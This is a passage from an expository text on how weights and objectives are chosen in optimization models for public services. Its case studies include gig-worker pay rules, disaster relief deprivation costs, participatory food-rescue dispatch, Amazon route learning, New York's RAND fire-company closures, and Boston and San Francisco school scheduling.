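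The two pay methods give the app different incentives. If it pays for connected time, locking a courier out for a waiting hour saves $17.96 immediately rather than through next year's rate, and several apps did begin to limit when couriers could log in. If it pays only for deliveries, an extra idle courier costs it nothing, so it can let so many log in that each gets little work. Neither method removes the conflict over idle time, since couriers risk losing access to the app under the first and waiting without pay under the second.

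The courier rule is harder to manipulate in one respect. A courier who is locked out for an hour loses that hour's pay, but the minimum for the remaining hours doesn't fall. Under the ride-hailing formula, lockouts could lower pay for every trip in the following year, even for drivers who were never locked out.

### Jobs, hours and prices

Employers commonly object that predictive scheduling laws hurt the workers they are meant to help, because a cautious manager who must pay to change a schedule may schedule fewer people in the first place. In *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full-Time Work*, Yelowitz (2022) found evidence for this objection. Using a national household survey, he estimated that the laws in San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Oregon raised the share of part-time workers by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs.

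Other researchers have not found such a fall in hours. Schneider and colleagues saw no clear change in usual weekly hours under five laws, nor any cut in wages or benefits. Kwon and Raman found no change in total working time in payroll records, though hiring fell by 12 percent in Philadelphia. Pickens and Sojourner found no effect on employment in New York's fast-food restaurants. Payroll records measure hours more directly than Yelowitz's survey, which did not record where people worked, so he had to assume they worked in the city where they lived. But the payroll study covers only three chains, and a law that many employers ignore would have little effect on jobs.

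Gruber found that Oregon's scheduling law had no overall effect on employment or hours, but in some of her models men gained work in groceries and restaurants and women lost it. Schneider and Harknett suggest that managers may have thought men easier to schedule under the new rules, or that men more readily accepted unlawful last-minute changes. Scheduling laws are partly meant to help mothers arrange childcare, so this result would be a serious drawback if it holds up elsewhere.

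For ride-hailing, the objection has mostly been about fares. The commission first proposed a raise of 6.1 percent and settled on 5 after Uber and Lyft warned of higher prices, according to Faruqi & Faruqi's *NYC's Taxi & Limousine Commission Approves Minimum Pay Hike and Lockout Protections* (2025). The 5 percent raise comes to about $1.38 on the sample trip, and the 1.1 points the commission dropped would have added about 30 cents. If the companies passed the whole raise on to passengers, some would presumably take the subway instead.

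Fewer trips would mean less work for drivers, and under the old formula the decline could have led to further declines. If passenger hours fell by 5 percent and drivers stayed logged in as long as before, the utilization rate would drop from 58 to 55.1 percent. The next year's minimum pay per trip would then rise by about 5 percent, giving the companies a reason to raise fares again. Leaving the adjustment to the commission avoids that cycle, but in a slow year drivers go unpaid for longer waits unless the commission acts.

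## Surveys, participatory design and weights inferred from past decisions

New York's taxi commission set a price on drivers' waiting time by regulation. Most planners have no such official figure, and a modeller who invents one is making a decision that affects other people. She can instead ask those people what the weight should be, or infer it from past decisions.

### The price of a day without water

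Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, argue that relief planners should minimize *social cost*, the cost of transport plus *deprivation cost*. Deprivation cost is the suffering of people who lack a good or service, expressed in money. They base this on welfare economics and the goal of the greatest good for the greatest number, which leads to a min-sum objective.

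Deprivation cost has to rise faster as time passes. A person without any water may die in about three days, but the first hour does little harm. Suppose the cost rose at a constant rate and reached the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, after 72 hours. The first hour would then cost about $190,000, and nobody would pay that to avoid an hour's thirst.

The shape of the cost curve affects who gets water first. Suppose t days without water cost a person 10t² dollars. A second day then adds $30 and a fifth day adds $90. One village has 100 people who have gone a day without water, another has 40 people who have gone four days, and the only truck can reach one village today and the other tomorrow. Making the larger village wait adds $3,000 and making the smaller one wait adds $3,600, so the truck goes to the smaller village first. At a flat rate per day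 it would go to the larger one first, however long the others had waited. Isolated places tend to come last when planners minimize the average arrival time, and a curve that steepens over time can protect them without a separate fairness term.

*Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions* (Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues, 2016) estimates the curve for drinking water using *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a good in a described situation. The estimated cost is non-linear in the time people go without water, which is evidence against any model that assigns the same cost to every hour. *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) builds social costs into models for distributing critical supplies.

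Other surveys ask people to choose among options instead of naming a price. Someone equally happy with water now for $12 or in six hours for $3 values avoiding the six-hour wait at $9. Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues estimated deprivation cost from such choices in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*. Macea, Amaya and colleagues asked people about buying water after different periods without it in *Evaluating economic impacts of water deprivation in humanitarian relief distribution*. They measured the harm as lost *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay.

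All these methods share the weakness that what people would pay depends on how much money they have. If the 40 people in the smaller village are poor and would pay half as much to avoid the same thirst, the cost of making them wait falls from $3,600 to $1,800, and the truck goes to the larger village.

Using one curve for everybody removes that problem but not the whole objection, because the decision can still depend on where the survey took place. Suppose a second truck would cost $2,000 and reach the larger village today. At the original prices, the suffering it prevents counts as $3,000, so the agency hires it. If the survey had taken place in a country where people would pay half as much, the same suffering would count as $1,500 and the 100 people would wait another day, even though the truck and its fuel may cost the same in both countries.

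Willingness to pay is also limited by what people have. A family with $200 cannot offer much more than that on the third day without water, so the curve may flatten just when the suffering is worst. Respondents who answer in comfort also have to imagine being thirsty.

A planner could ask people to answer in days of work, which poor households can also offer, but she would still need to convert those days into diesel. Or she could minimize deprivation first and use transport cost only to break ties, but that strict priority would send a helicopter to save one person an hour's wait. It also wouldn't avoid the wealth problem if the deprivation curves differ between villages.

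*Humanitarian logistics optimization models*, a review of relief models, reports that only 10 percent of the articles it covered involved practitioners in modelling decisions, and that the objectives in the literature differed greatly from the priorities of practitioners in Mexico.

### Models that vote

People who can't assign a numerical weight to a goal may still be able to say which of two deliveries matters more. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used such judgments to design dispatch software with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops call the charity when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher picks an organization to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the food. Sending food to the nearest recipient shortens volunteers'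 drives but tends to favour recipients in wealthier areas, where donors are often located.

The 23 participants came from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. They worked with eight factors, including travel time, poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had already studied the views of the charity's stakeholders in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The WeBuildAI team kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and for which it had reliable data. It left out how fast a recipient could hand out the food, although some people had raised it.

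Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients, and a program fitted a weight to each factor from the answers. Those who continued then wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. Later they saw how well the fitted model and their own rule predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons, and picked the one that represented them better. Of the fifteen who got this far, ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rule.

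The two methods could produce different weights for the same person. One staff member favoured poverty and income in her written rule but put more weight on travel time when choosing between pairs, because the pairs made her think about daily operations. She kept the fitted model and said that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule, although it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. He thought that policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. Neither made an obvious mistake, so it is hard to say that a person has one true set of weights that a survey can find.

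When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with the *Borda count*, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Participants thought the groups should have unequal influence, and on average they gave staff 46 votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

Suppose the choice is between a near pantry, a middling one and a far, poor one. The staff's models rank them in that order, the recipients' and volunteers' models rank them in the reverse order, and the donors' models put the middling pantry first and the far one second. The near pantry gets 92 points, the far one 97 and the middling one 111, so the middling pantry wins although only the donors' models put it first. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with the reasons for their scores, and makes the final choice.

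Lee, Kusbit and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the software's first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per recipient | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

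Picking recipients at random gave a Gini coefficient of 0.32, so the voting models came fairly close to an even spread while also favouring poorer areas. The models improved both equity and distance, which suggests that the dispatchers were not trading one for the other. Dispatchers tended to pick organizations they remembered from recent deliveries.

The replay probably overstates the software's performance. It left out recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it assumed that everyone else would accept and that a volunteer would be available. Some of the dispatchers' longer trips may have come after a closer recipient refused. The Gini coefficient also counts a carload for a pantry with 500 clients the same as one for a programme with 20, and the participants disagreed about whether size should matter.

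The people who eat the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked. Staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had a bachelor's degree. Each participant's influence also depended on how many people from their group took part. Three employees shared 46 votes and six donors shared 11, so each employee's model counted for about eight times as much as each donor's. Surveys can reach many more people, as Boston's did when it asked families about school hours, but a short questionnaire gives people less time to reconsider their answers.

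All the participants said the process made them see the software as fairer and trust it more, though one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and income. An organization could want that trust without giving up much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that participatory projects differ widely and lack shared principles, so the word "participatory" alone does not show whether participants' answers changed the formula. At 412 Food Rescue, the formula used the participants' models directly.

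### Objectives inferred from decisions

*Inverse optimization* uses decisions instead of questionnaires. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) defines it as finding the objective or constraints that make those decisions optimal or nearly optimal.

For the dispatcher, b/a is again the most extra miles she would drive to avoid one minute of lateness. On Monday she drives 12 extra miles to avoid 30 minutes of lateness, so b/a is at least 0.4. On Tuesday she refuses to drive 18 extra miles to avoid 20 minutes, so b/a is at most 0.9. Any value in that range is consistent with both decisions.

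On Wednesday the dispatcher accepts 15 extra miles to save only 10 minutes, which implies a weight of at least 1.5 miles per minute, so no single weight fits all three days. A common method then adds up how far each decision falls short of the best one under a given weight, and picks the weight with the smallest total. Here that weight is 0.9, which makes Monday's and Tuesday's decisions optimal and Wednesday's the equivalent of six miles worse than the best choice. But suppose Wednesday's customer was a hospital and the dispatcher has a rule about hospitals. The method has then mixed that rule into her general weight on lateness. If the model includes the rule separately, the weight can again be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

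In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show how badly a missing rule can distort the weights. They simulated a production planner who never makes more than five products at one plant. A model that could include this rule recovered it and gave total return a weight of 48.8, against 1 for each of the other two goals. Without the rule, all three weights came out as 1.00. Someone reading those weights would wrongly conclude that the planner cared equally about all three goals.

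### Amazon's routing challenge

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a contest to predict the order in which experienced drivers make their deliveries. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers drove in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Contestants trained their programs on 6,112 of these routes. The other 3,072 were the test, and a lower score meant a closer match to the driver's order.

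In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, the winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), computed the quickest possible route for each of 1,107 training routes that Amazon had rated "high" quality.

| Route | Average travel time (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest route | 181 | 0.070 |
| Quickest route that finishes each zone before the next | 187 | 0.049 |
| Driver's own route | 204 | 0 |

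The drivers' routes took 12.9 percent longer than the quickest ones. Some of the extra time may not be waste, because drivers know where they can park and which stops they can serve together on foot, and the travel times don't account for this.

Cook and colleagues turned patterns they found in the routes into penalties, while Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, learned costs from the routes. Amazon divides each city into small zones, and drivers usually finish one zone before they enter the next. The method first sets the cost of travel between each pair of zones to the distance between them. It then computes the best route under the current costs, compares it with the driver's, and adjusts the costs to bring the two closer. If drivers avoid a link more than its length explains, its cost goes up. The adjusted costs changed by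 28.6 percent on average. With extra penalties for leaving a group of related zones too early, the method scored 0.0302, which would have placed second among the 48 finalists. A general version without those penalties scored 0.0535, which would have placed eleventh.

Holani and colleagues found the same pattern on the Amazon data with a different method. Learned costs alone scored 0.0571, rules about groups of zones alone scored 0.0573, and the two together scored 0.0533.

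It is less clear whose preferences these are. Amazon gave drivers a computed route that they could adjust, and it also drew the zones and wrote the zone codes that the rules rely on. A program that learns to finish one zone before the next may therefore be learning partly from Amazon's own software. Cook and colleagues expected the broad shape of the routes to come from Amazon and the local changes from drivers, but nobody outside the company could check, because it did not release the computed routes. Researchers who have both the planned and the driven routes can separate the planner's influence from the drivers'. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) does this for log transport, learning unwritten constraints from the differences between the plans and the trips that drivers made.

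### Copying the past

A program that imitates drivers' routes can also miss delivery windows about as often as the drivers do. Amazon had promised some customers a delivery window, and the drivers missed 647 of these windows on the 1,107 routes. The contest rewarded similarity to the drivers' routes. When Cook and colleagues ignored the windows, their program missed between 667 and 695. When they added a penalty for lateness, it missed none and its score hardly changed. But adding the windows to their best set of rules made the score significantly worse, so the winning program included no penalty for missing them. The misses were few among more than 163,000 stops.

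A cost learned from drivers' past routes doesn't show why they chose those routes. Drivers may put off visiting a zone because the streets are narrow, because an earlier driver was robbed there, or because they dislike the people who live there. All three raise the learned cost of going there, so software that minimizes the cost will tend to schedule the zone late. Every stop still gets its parcels, so the harm is limited to later delivery for people in that zone. But the company's objective now includes the drivers' habit as a number, and someone who reads it later may mistake it for a fact about the roads.

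One defence is to copy only good decisions. Amazon rated each route high, medium or low and tested the contestants only on high-rated routes. Merchán and colleagues say the ratings drew on delivery defects and on measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Combining these into one rating requires weights, which they do not give. The contestants were therefore inferring an objective from routes selected using another, unpublished objective.

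*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) points out that matching drivers' preferences does not necessarily minimize the cost of a route, a main aim of the industry. It proposes treating the two as separate objectives. Someone must then decide how many extra minutes a familiar route is worth. The drivers' own routes take 23 minutes longer than the quickest, but this does not determine how much extra time the company should be willing to pay for.

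The food charity shows that asking people and inferring weights from their decisions can give very different results. Its dispatchers' records would have been ideal for inverse optimization, with hundreds of decisions a month by experienced people. A program trained on them would have looked for weights that made it nearly optimal to send 70 percent of the food to 20 percent of the recipients. When the same staff answered questions about who should get the food, models built from their answers were combined with others in a vote, which spread the food more evenly. The records reflected what busy people could remember, which nobody at the charity had chosen as a goal.

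## Case histories of fire stations in New York and school buses in Boston and San Francisco

New York closed fire companies in the 1970s based on a model's results, and Boston and San Francisco later used models to redraw their school timetables. In each city, mathematicians built the model and officials made the decision, so when residents suffered or protested, it was often unclear which group to blame.

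### The square-root law

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources barely changed. Some fire companies, each an engine or ladder truck with its crew, were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay turned to the RAND Corporation, which had mostly done military research, and together they set up the New York City-Rand Institute. Its fire project lasted from January 1968 to September 1975. Green and Kolesar (2004) give a history of the project, which Peter Kolesar worked on, in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*.

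The department's biggest questions were how many companies the city needed and where to put them. Kolesar wondered aloud whether some simple law might answer both. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied at once that the distance an engine has to travel falls with the square root of the number of companies. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, gives the formula as

D = c · √(A/N),

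where D is the average distance from an incident to the nearest free company, A is the area of the district, N is the number of companies free at that moment, and c is a constant that depends on the street layout and on how the companies are spread out. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many companies. To convert distance into time, the team timed fire engines on real runs. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some of the stopwatches ended up against firehouse walls.

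N, the number of free companies, depends on how busy the district is. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) predicts travel time from a district's area, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate and how long an alarm keeps companies busy. If a district has four calls an hour and each occupies one company for half an hour, two companies are out on average, so N is two less than the number stationed there.

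### Balancing response times

The project judged plans by their response times. In a 1975 article that Thomson (2012) quotes in *Fire Department Performance Management*, its researchers presumed that quicker responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". They looked for regions where the department could close a company and still respond as fast as it did in other regions with the same hazard rating, and they called this improving the balance.

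As a simplified example of how balancing affects a crowded district, suppose that two districts have similar buildings, and so the same hazard rating, that c is 0.6, and that each run takes one company.

| | Crowded district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Area (square miles) | 4 | 9 |
| Companies free on average | 16 | 9 |
| Runs per day | 96 | 4 |
| Average distance (miles) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average distance after losing two companies | 0.32 | 0.68 |
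| Extra driving per day, over all runs (miles) | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The crowded district looks twice as well served, so a planner who wants balance closes companies there. Engines then travel about 110 feet farther on an average run, which hardly anyone would notice. But the crowded district has 96 runs a day and the quiet one has four, so closing two companies in the crowded district adds about six times as much driving as closing two in the quiet one. A planner who wanted to minimize the total distance to all fires would therefore close companies in the quiet district. Balancing treats the district as the unit of fairness, so both districts count equally despite the difference in runs.

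The average also hides the effect of closures on bad nights. Suppose calls in the crowded district triple to twelve an hour and each now takes an hour, so twelve companies are out. If 18 are stationed there, six are free and the average distance is 0.49 miles. If the city has closed two, four are free and the distance is 0.60 miles. On such a night, when a delay is most likely to matter, the closures add five times as much distance as on an average day.

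Thomson describes the choice as one between equity, meaning equal response times for everyone, and efficiency, meaning fire companies clustered near known hazards. In this case, equity defined that way favoured taking companies away from the districts with the most fires, many of which were poor.

### What the model predicted and what the city did

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. In the areas with the most fires, it also began sending fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the modellers' own 1975 account, reports savings of more than $5 million a year, less work for the companies and a more equitable distribution of companies across the city. The savings came to a little over one percent of the department's $375 million operating budget.

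The city continued its cuts, removing 35 companies between 1972 and 1975, according to the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace. In 1975 it also reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. The travel-time formula has no variable for crew size, so a planner who looked only at travel time would have seen no loss from the smaller crews, although a smaller engine crew has fewer people to stretch the hose.

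The formula predicts how travel times change with the number of fire companies, but somebody else decides how much money to save and what delay is tolerable. The researchers and the department together chose travel time as the measure and equal travel times as the goal. RAND said the city had based its changes only partly on the model. Green and Kolesar add that the department took credit or let RAND take the blame, as it found convenient. The project therefore bears some responsibility for the closures of 1972, which its researchers presented as a success, but its share in the later closures is harder to establish.

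### The Wallaces' charge and the modellers' reply

Thomson summarizes the Wallaces' four main criticisms. The project relied on calculated travel times when it could have used records of deaths, injuries, damage and workload. Its researchers checked their models only against another model, a simulation of the fire department. The cuts worsened nearly every measure of firefighting. This decline set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next.

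Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, place the closures in a political history. In a January 1970 memo, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an adviser to President Nixon, recommended a period of "benign neglect" of racial issues and used New York's fire alarms as evidence of social pathology. Wallace and Wallace found that he had taken the data, and some of the wording, from the Rand fire project. In 1976 Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant speeding up population loss in declining neighbourhoods so that the city could concentrate its service cuts there. These documents are good evidence of officials' attitudes but provide little evidence about the formula, and Starr made his proposal after the institute had closed.

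The Wallaces made their case in *Management Science* in 1980, in a comment on Jan Chaiken's paper about transferring the models to other cities. The modellers objected in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that Chaiken's paper barely mentioned New York and that the Wallaces were using it to repeat allegations they had made for more than three years. These objections may be true, but they concern relevance and don't settle whether the closures led to more fires. Twenty-four years later, Green and Kolesar counted the Wallaces among "left-leaning commentators" who portrayed the researchers as Dr. Strangeloves, and described the fire project as by many accounts the institute's greatest success.

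Their history helps answer one of the technical criticisms. The team tested new dispatch rules and deployment tactics in a simulation, because trying them in a real city would have been dangerous or expensive. But it based its estimate of travel time on timed runs, and researchers later confirmed the estimate in other cities. The Wallaces' criticism is stronger on what happens after the engine arrives, because a model that predicts travel times accurately may still not reliably predict how many buildings burn.

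### How far the closures explain the fires

Alarms had almost doubled by 1968, four years before the closures of November 1972. The Wallaces themselves date the faster spread of fires through poor neighbourhoods to 1968, the year a labour arbitration forced the city to open 16 new companies there. These dates rule out the simplest version of their claim, that the closures started the rise, but the closures could still have made it much worse.

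Alarms are also an imperfect measure of building fires because, as Wallace and Wallace point out, they include false alarms, burning rubbish and emergencies unrelated to fire. Alarms could double without the number of burning homes doubling, so the early figures do not rule out a later, separate increase in building fires.

It is hard to estimate how much the closures contributed to the fires. Between 1972 and 1975 the same districts lost companies, got fewer engines for many alarms and ended up with smaller crews, while landlords were abandoning buildings, which can also catch fire. A difference-in-differences study could mislead, because the city tended to close companies where fires were frequent. If fires were already increasing faster in those districts, the estimated effect of the closures would include that earlier trend. It seems likely that fewer companies and smaller crews let more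 fires grow, and that some of those fires made neighbouring buildings uninhabitable, but this evidence falls well short of showing that the closures caused the burning of the South Bronx.

### The closures of 2003 and the list of 2011

New York later used the same kind of reasoning again. Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six fire companies in 2003, and in May 2011 the fire department listed 20 more for closure. It based the list on average response times, the number of runs each company made, and a measure of each company's work at fires in occupied buildings. Thomson objects that this measure counts a pot burning on a stove the same as a serious fire.

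Thomson examined records of more than 21,000 serious building fires from 2002 to 2010 and found that 21 of the 26 closures or proposed closures were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In census tracts with an above-average number of serious fires, 22 percent of residents were poor, compared with 14 percent in the other tracts. The pattern comes from a cycle in which the city adds companies where fires are frequent when it has money, and the short response times that result make the same companies look expendable when money runs out. Thomson recommends that the department protect companies where fires occur and consider response times only after that.

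The figure of 21 out of 26 would mean more with a baseline. If most of the city's companies are in or near such areas, as the cycle implies, even a random list would include many companies from those areas, and counting neighbouring areas raises the figure further. The comparison still shows that a list that protects average response time doesn't protect the places with the most fires.

Thomson also shows that the citywide average gives residents little information. The average response time for serious fires was 4 minutes and 1 second, but about 46 percent of responses took longer than four minutes.

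### Fewer buses in Boston

Boston's school district spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport, more per student than any other U.S. district. Planners drew the bus routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. In 2017 the district held a competition for a better method, and a team from MIT won. Its members were Dimitris Bertsimas, a co-author of *The Price of Fairness*, and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

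The method in *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) first assigns students to bus stops, minimizing the number of stops plus a weight times the total distance that students walk. Next it links each school's stops into trips, minimizing the number of trips plus a weight times the minutes students spend on the bus. It repeats this with different weights to produce several possible plans for each school. It then picks one plan per school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible, and finally sets each bus's schedule for the day.

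The choice among several plans matters because one bus can serve several schools. Suppose school A opens 45 minutes before school B and uses two buses. One long trip could collect all of B's students, but a bus coming from A would take 55 minutes to make that trip and arrive late, so the district would need a third bus. If B's students are split between two 35-minute trips, the two buses from A can make both, and the district needs no third bus. In tests on simulated districts, choosing between two plans for each school cut the number of buses by 20 percent.

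At some settings of the weights, students' average walk to the stop in simulated districts could fall by more than a quarter with only one or two additional stops per school. A district that gave walking no weight would have made children walk farther for almost no benefit.

The method needed 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. The district was cautious and removed only 50 in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* puts the cut at 7 percent of the fleet and reports that the district used the method for two consecutive years. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Some children's rides can get longer even when the average stays the same, though the method caps each student's time on the bus.

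### The start times that Boston inherited

A district can save far more buses if it also chooses when each school opens. In 1990, Boston assigned its schools start times of 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 and promised to rotate schools through those times every five years. It never did, and most schools still had their 1990 times.

By 2017, 74 percent of high-school students started before 8:00, although doctors recommend that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Poorer high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Elementary schools opened later in richer neighbourhoods, and the correlation between a neighbourhood's median income and its average elementary start time was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These inequalities came from a timetable that the city had stopped revising, not from software.

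The medical evidence favours later school starts for teenagers, but a parent who has to be at work at 8:00 may prefer an elementary school that opens at 7:30. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that their survey did not show whether households with different incomes want different start times for their younger children.

### How the survey scored preferences

In 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, and the district decided that a parent's answer should count twice as much as a staff member's. The rescaling removes the differences between people who generally give high marks and people who generally give low ones, but it also removes the strength of their feelings. A parent who rates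 the best time 7 and the worst 6 has as much influence as one who rates them 7 and 1, even if the second parent would lose a job over the worst time.

Schools with more disadvantaged students returned fewer answers. To steady the scores of schools with few replies, the researchers added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of the whole city. Suppose three parents reply at one school and give a 7:30 start an average score of 0.9, while the city's average is 0.3. The school's score becomes 0.6, with the city's average given half the weight. At a school with 97 replies and the same average, the score would be 0.88. This is a standard way to reduce noise, but here it tended to pull the scores of poorer schools closer to the city's average.

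The district used the survey less than it had planned. Parents tended to favour times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school, and raising average satisfaction by one point could require dozens more buses. Asking which general goals people shared seemed more useful.

### Boston's weighted objective

After another round of consultation, the district settled on four main goals, which it wanted to achieve equitably. More high-school students should start after 8:00, and fewer elementary students should finish after 4:00. Schools with many special education students should have priority, and savings on buses should go to classrooms.

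The model turns each goal into a penalty and minimizes a weighted sum of the penalties. The district chooses the weights, which determine, for example, how many students must avoid an early start to justify adding a bus. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of combinations and found that Boston could greatly reduce both early high school starts and late elementary school dismissals at little or no cost.

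An objective can include equity as the squared difference between the average costs of two groups of schools, such as those in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This measure improves when the better-off group gets worse times and nobody gains, the same flaw that Matl and colleagues found in the range of drivers' workloads. The other goals in the sum count against this result, but only as far as their weights allow.

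The schedule the district chose would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. It would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms.

### The vote and the protests

On December 6, 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that future start times should optimize these goals. The district published the times for individual schools the next day, so the committee approved the criteria before families could see how the new times would affect them.

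The new schedule changed the start times of 84 percent of schools, as law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Parents faced new afternoon childcare costs, and families with several children faced up to three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters drowned out the superintendent at a committee meeting. On December 22 the district announced that it would not introduce the new times the following autumn. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this as a delay to allow more time to adjust the weights, but K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported in 2019 that the district had tabled the changes while it kept working with the team on bus routes.

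### Two explanations of Boston's failure

Some observers think that well-placed parents defeated a fair plan. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab takes this view in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, though he had at first sided with the protesters and signed a newspaper article criticizing the district. The MIT team then showed him a photograph of the protest in which almost everyone was white, although only about 15 percent of families in the city's public schools are white. The figures on equity support his view. Under the old timetable, white students were the only group whose most common start time was in the popular slot between 8:00 and 9:00, which 39 percent of them had. Under the new one, about 54 percent of every major racial and ethnic group would have had that slot.

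But a photograph of one meeting shows who had time to attend, not everyone who objected. Goodman reports that two civil rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee, also opposed the plan. They argued that the change would be hardest on lower-income households, whose working hours are less flexible. The equity figures compare the old times with the new ones but leave out the burden of switching.

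The disruption to families from changing school times is central to the rival explanation, that the objective was incomplete and the consent inadequate. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for changing a school's time among the goals the model could handle and the possibilities they had explored with the district, but it was not one of the four main goals. Suppose that swapping the times of a school that opens at 7:30 and one that opens at 9:30 saves one bus and affects 800 families. Without a penalty, the software makes the swap. If an hour's change for one family counts as even 0.002 of a bus, the two-hour change for 800 families counts as 3.2 buses, and the software leaves the times as they are.

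The consultation did not make up for the missing term. It reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings. But an opinion piece in the Bay State Banner, written on behalf of parents and students in the Boston Education Justice Alliance, objected that officials had asked about starting high schools later and never about starting elementary schools earlier. The same bus can serve both only if they start at different times. Parents who agreed that teenagers need sleep had not been told that this might require their six-year-old to start at 7:15, nor had they agreed to how the two would be weighed against each other.

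The two explanations are compatible. The plan probably did treat groups more equally in the long run, while imposing sudden changes that poorer families were least able to adjust to. The evidence does not support the conclusion of Bertsimas and colleagues that the method lets leaders decide on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". The community had agreed on a list of goals, but the plan also depended on the weights given to those goals and on the missing penalty. When the team became a finalist for the 2019 Edelman award, Bertsimas said, according to K-12 Dive, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." Parents might answer that they had better information about their own child's morning than the model used.

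Ito thinks the team could also have limited the most extreme results, such as schools that would have ended at 1:30 p.m., by adding a few constraints. Goodman suggests giving families a way to see how a change at one school would affect the others, and a right to contest the outcome.

### Spreadsheets in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin got another chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help. A 2019 state law required middle schools to open no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and the district had until the autumn of 2022 to comply. The district's schools opened at up to 18 different times. Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that Boston had taught him that a schedule must not wreck the bus budget, but that it matters more to let people who know the district explore what is possible.

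Together with Zhen Lian, the two built a rougher estimate of transport costs that let them compute a new schedule in tens of seconds, compared with about 30 minutes in Boston. The software narrowed more than a septillion possible schedules to a few thousand reasonable ones. Officials could then tick boxes in an online spreadsheet to see the schedules that met their conditions. A planner who can see many schedules with similar costs can choose among them for reasons outside the objective, so nobody has to put a number on every reason beforehand.

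*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, also includes a simple mathematical model of how researchers and officials work together. In the model, when each side has to wait for the other, the waiting delays the whole project, and making the two less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. In Boston, every new question from an official had to go back to the researchers, whereas the spreadsheet let San Francisco's officials answer many of their own questions.

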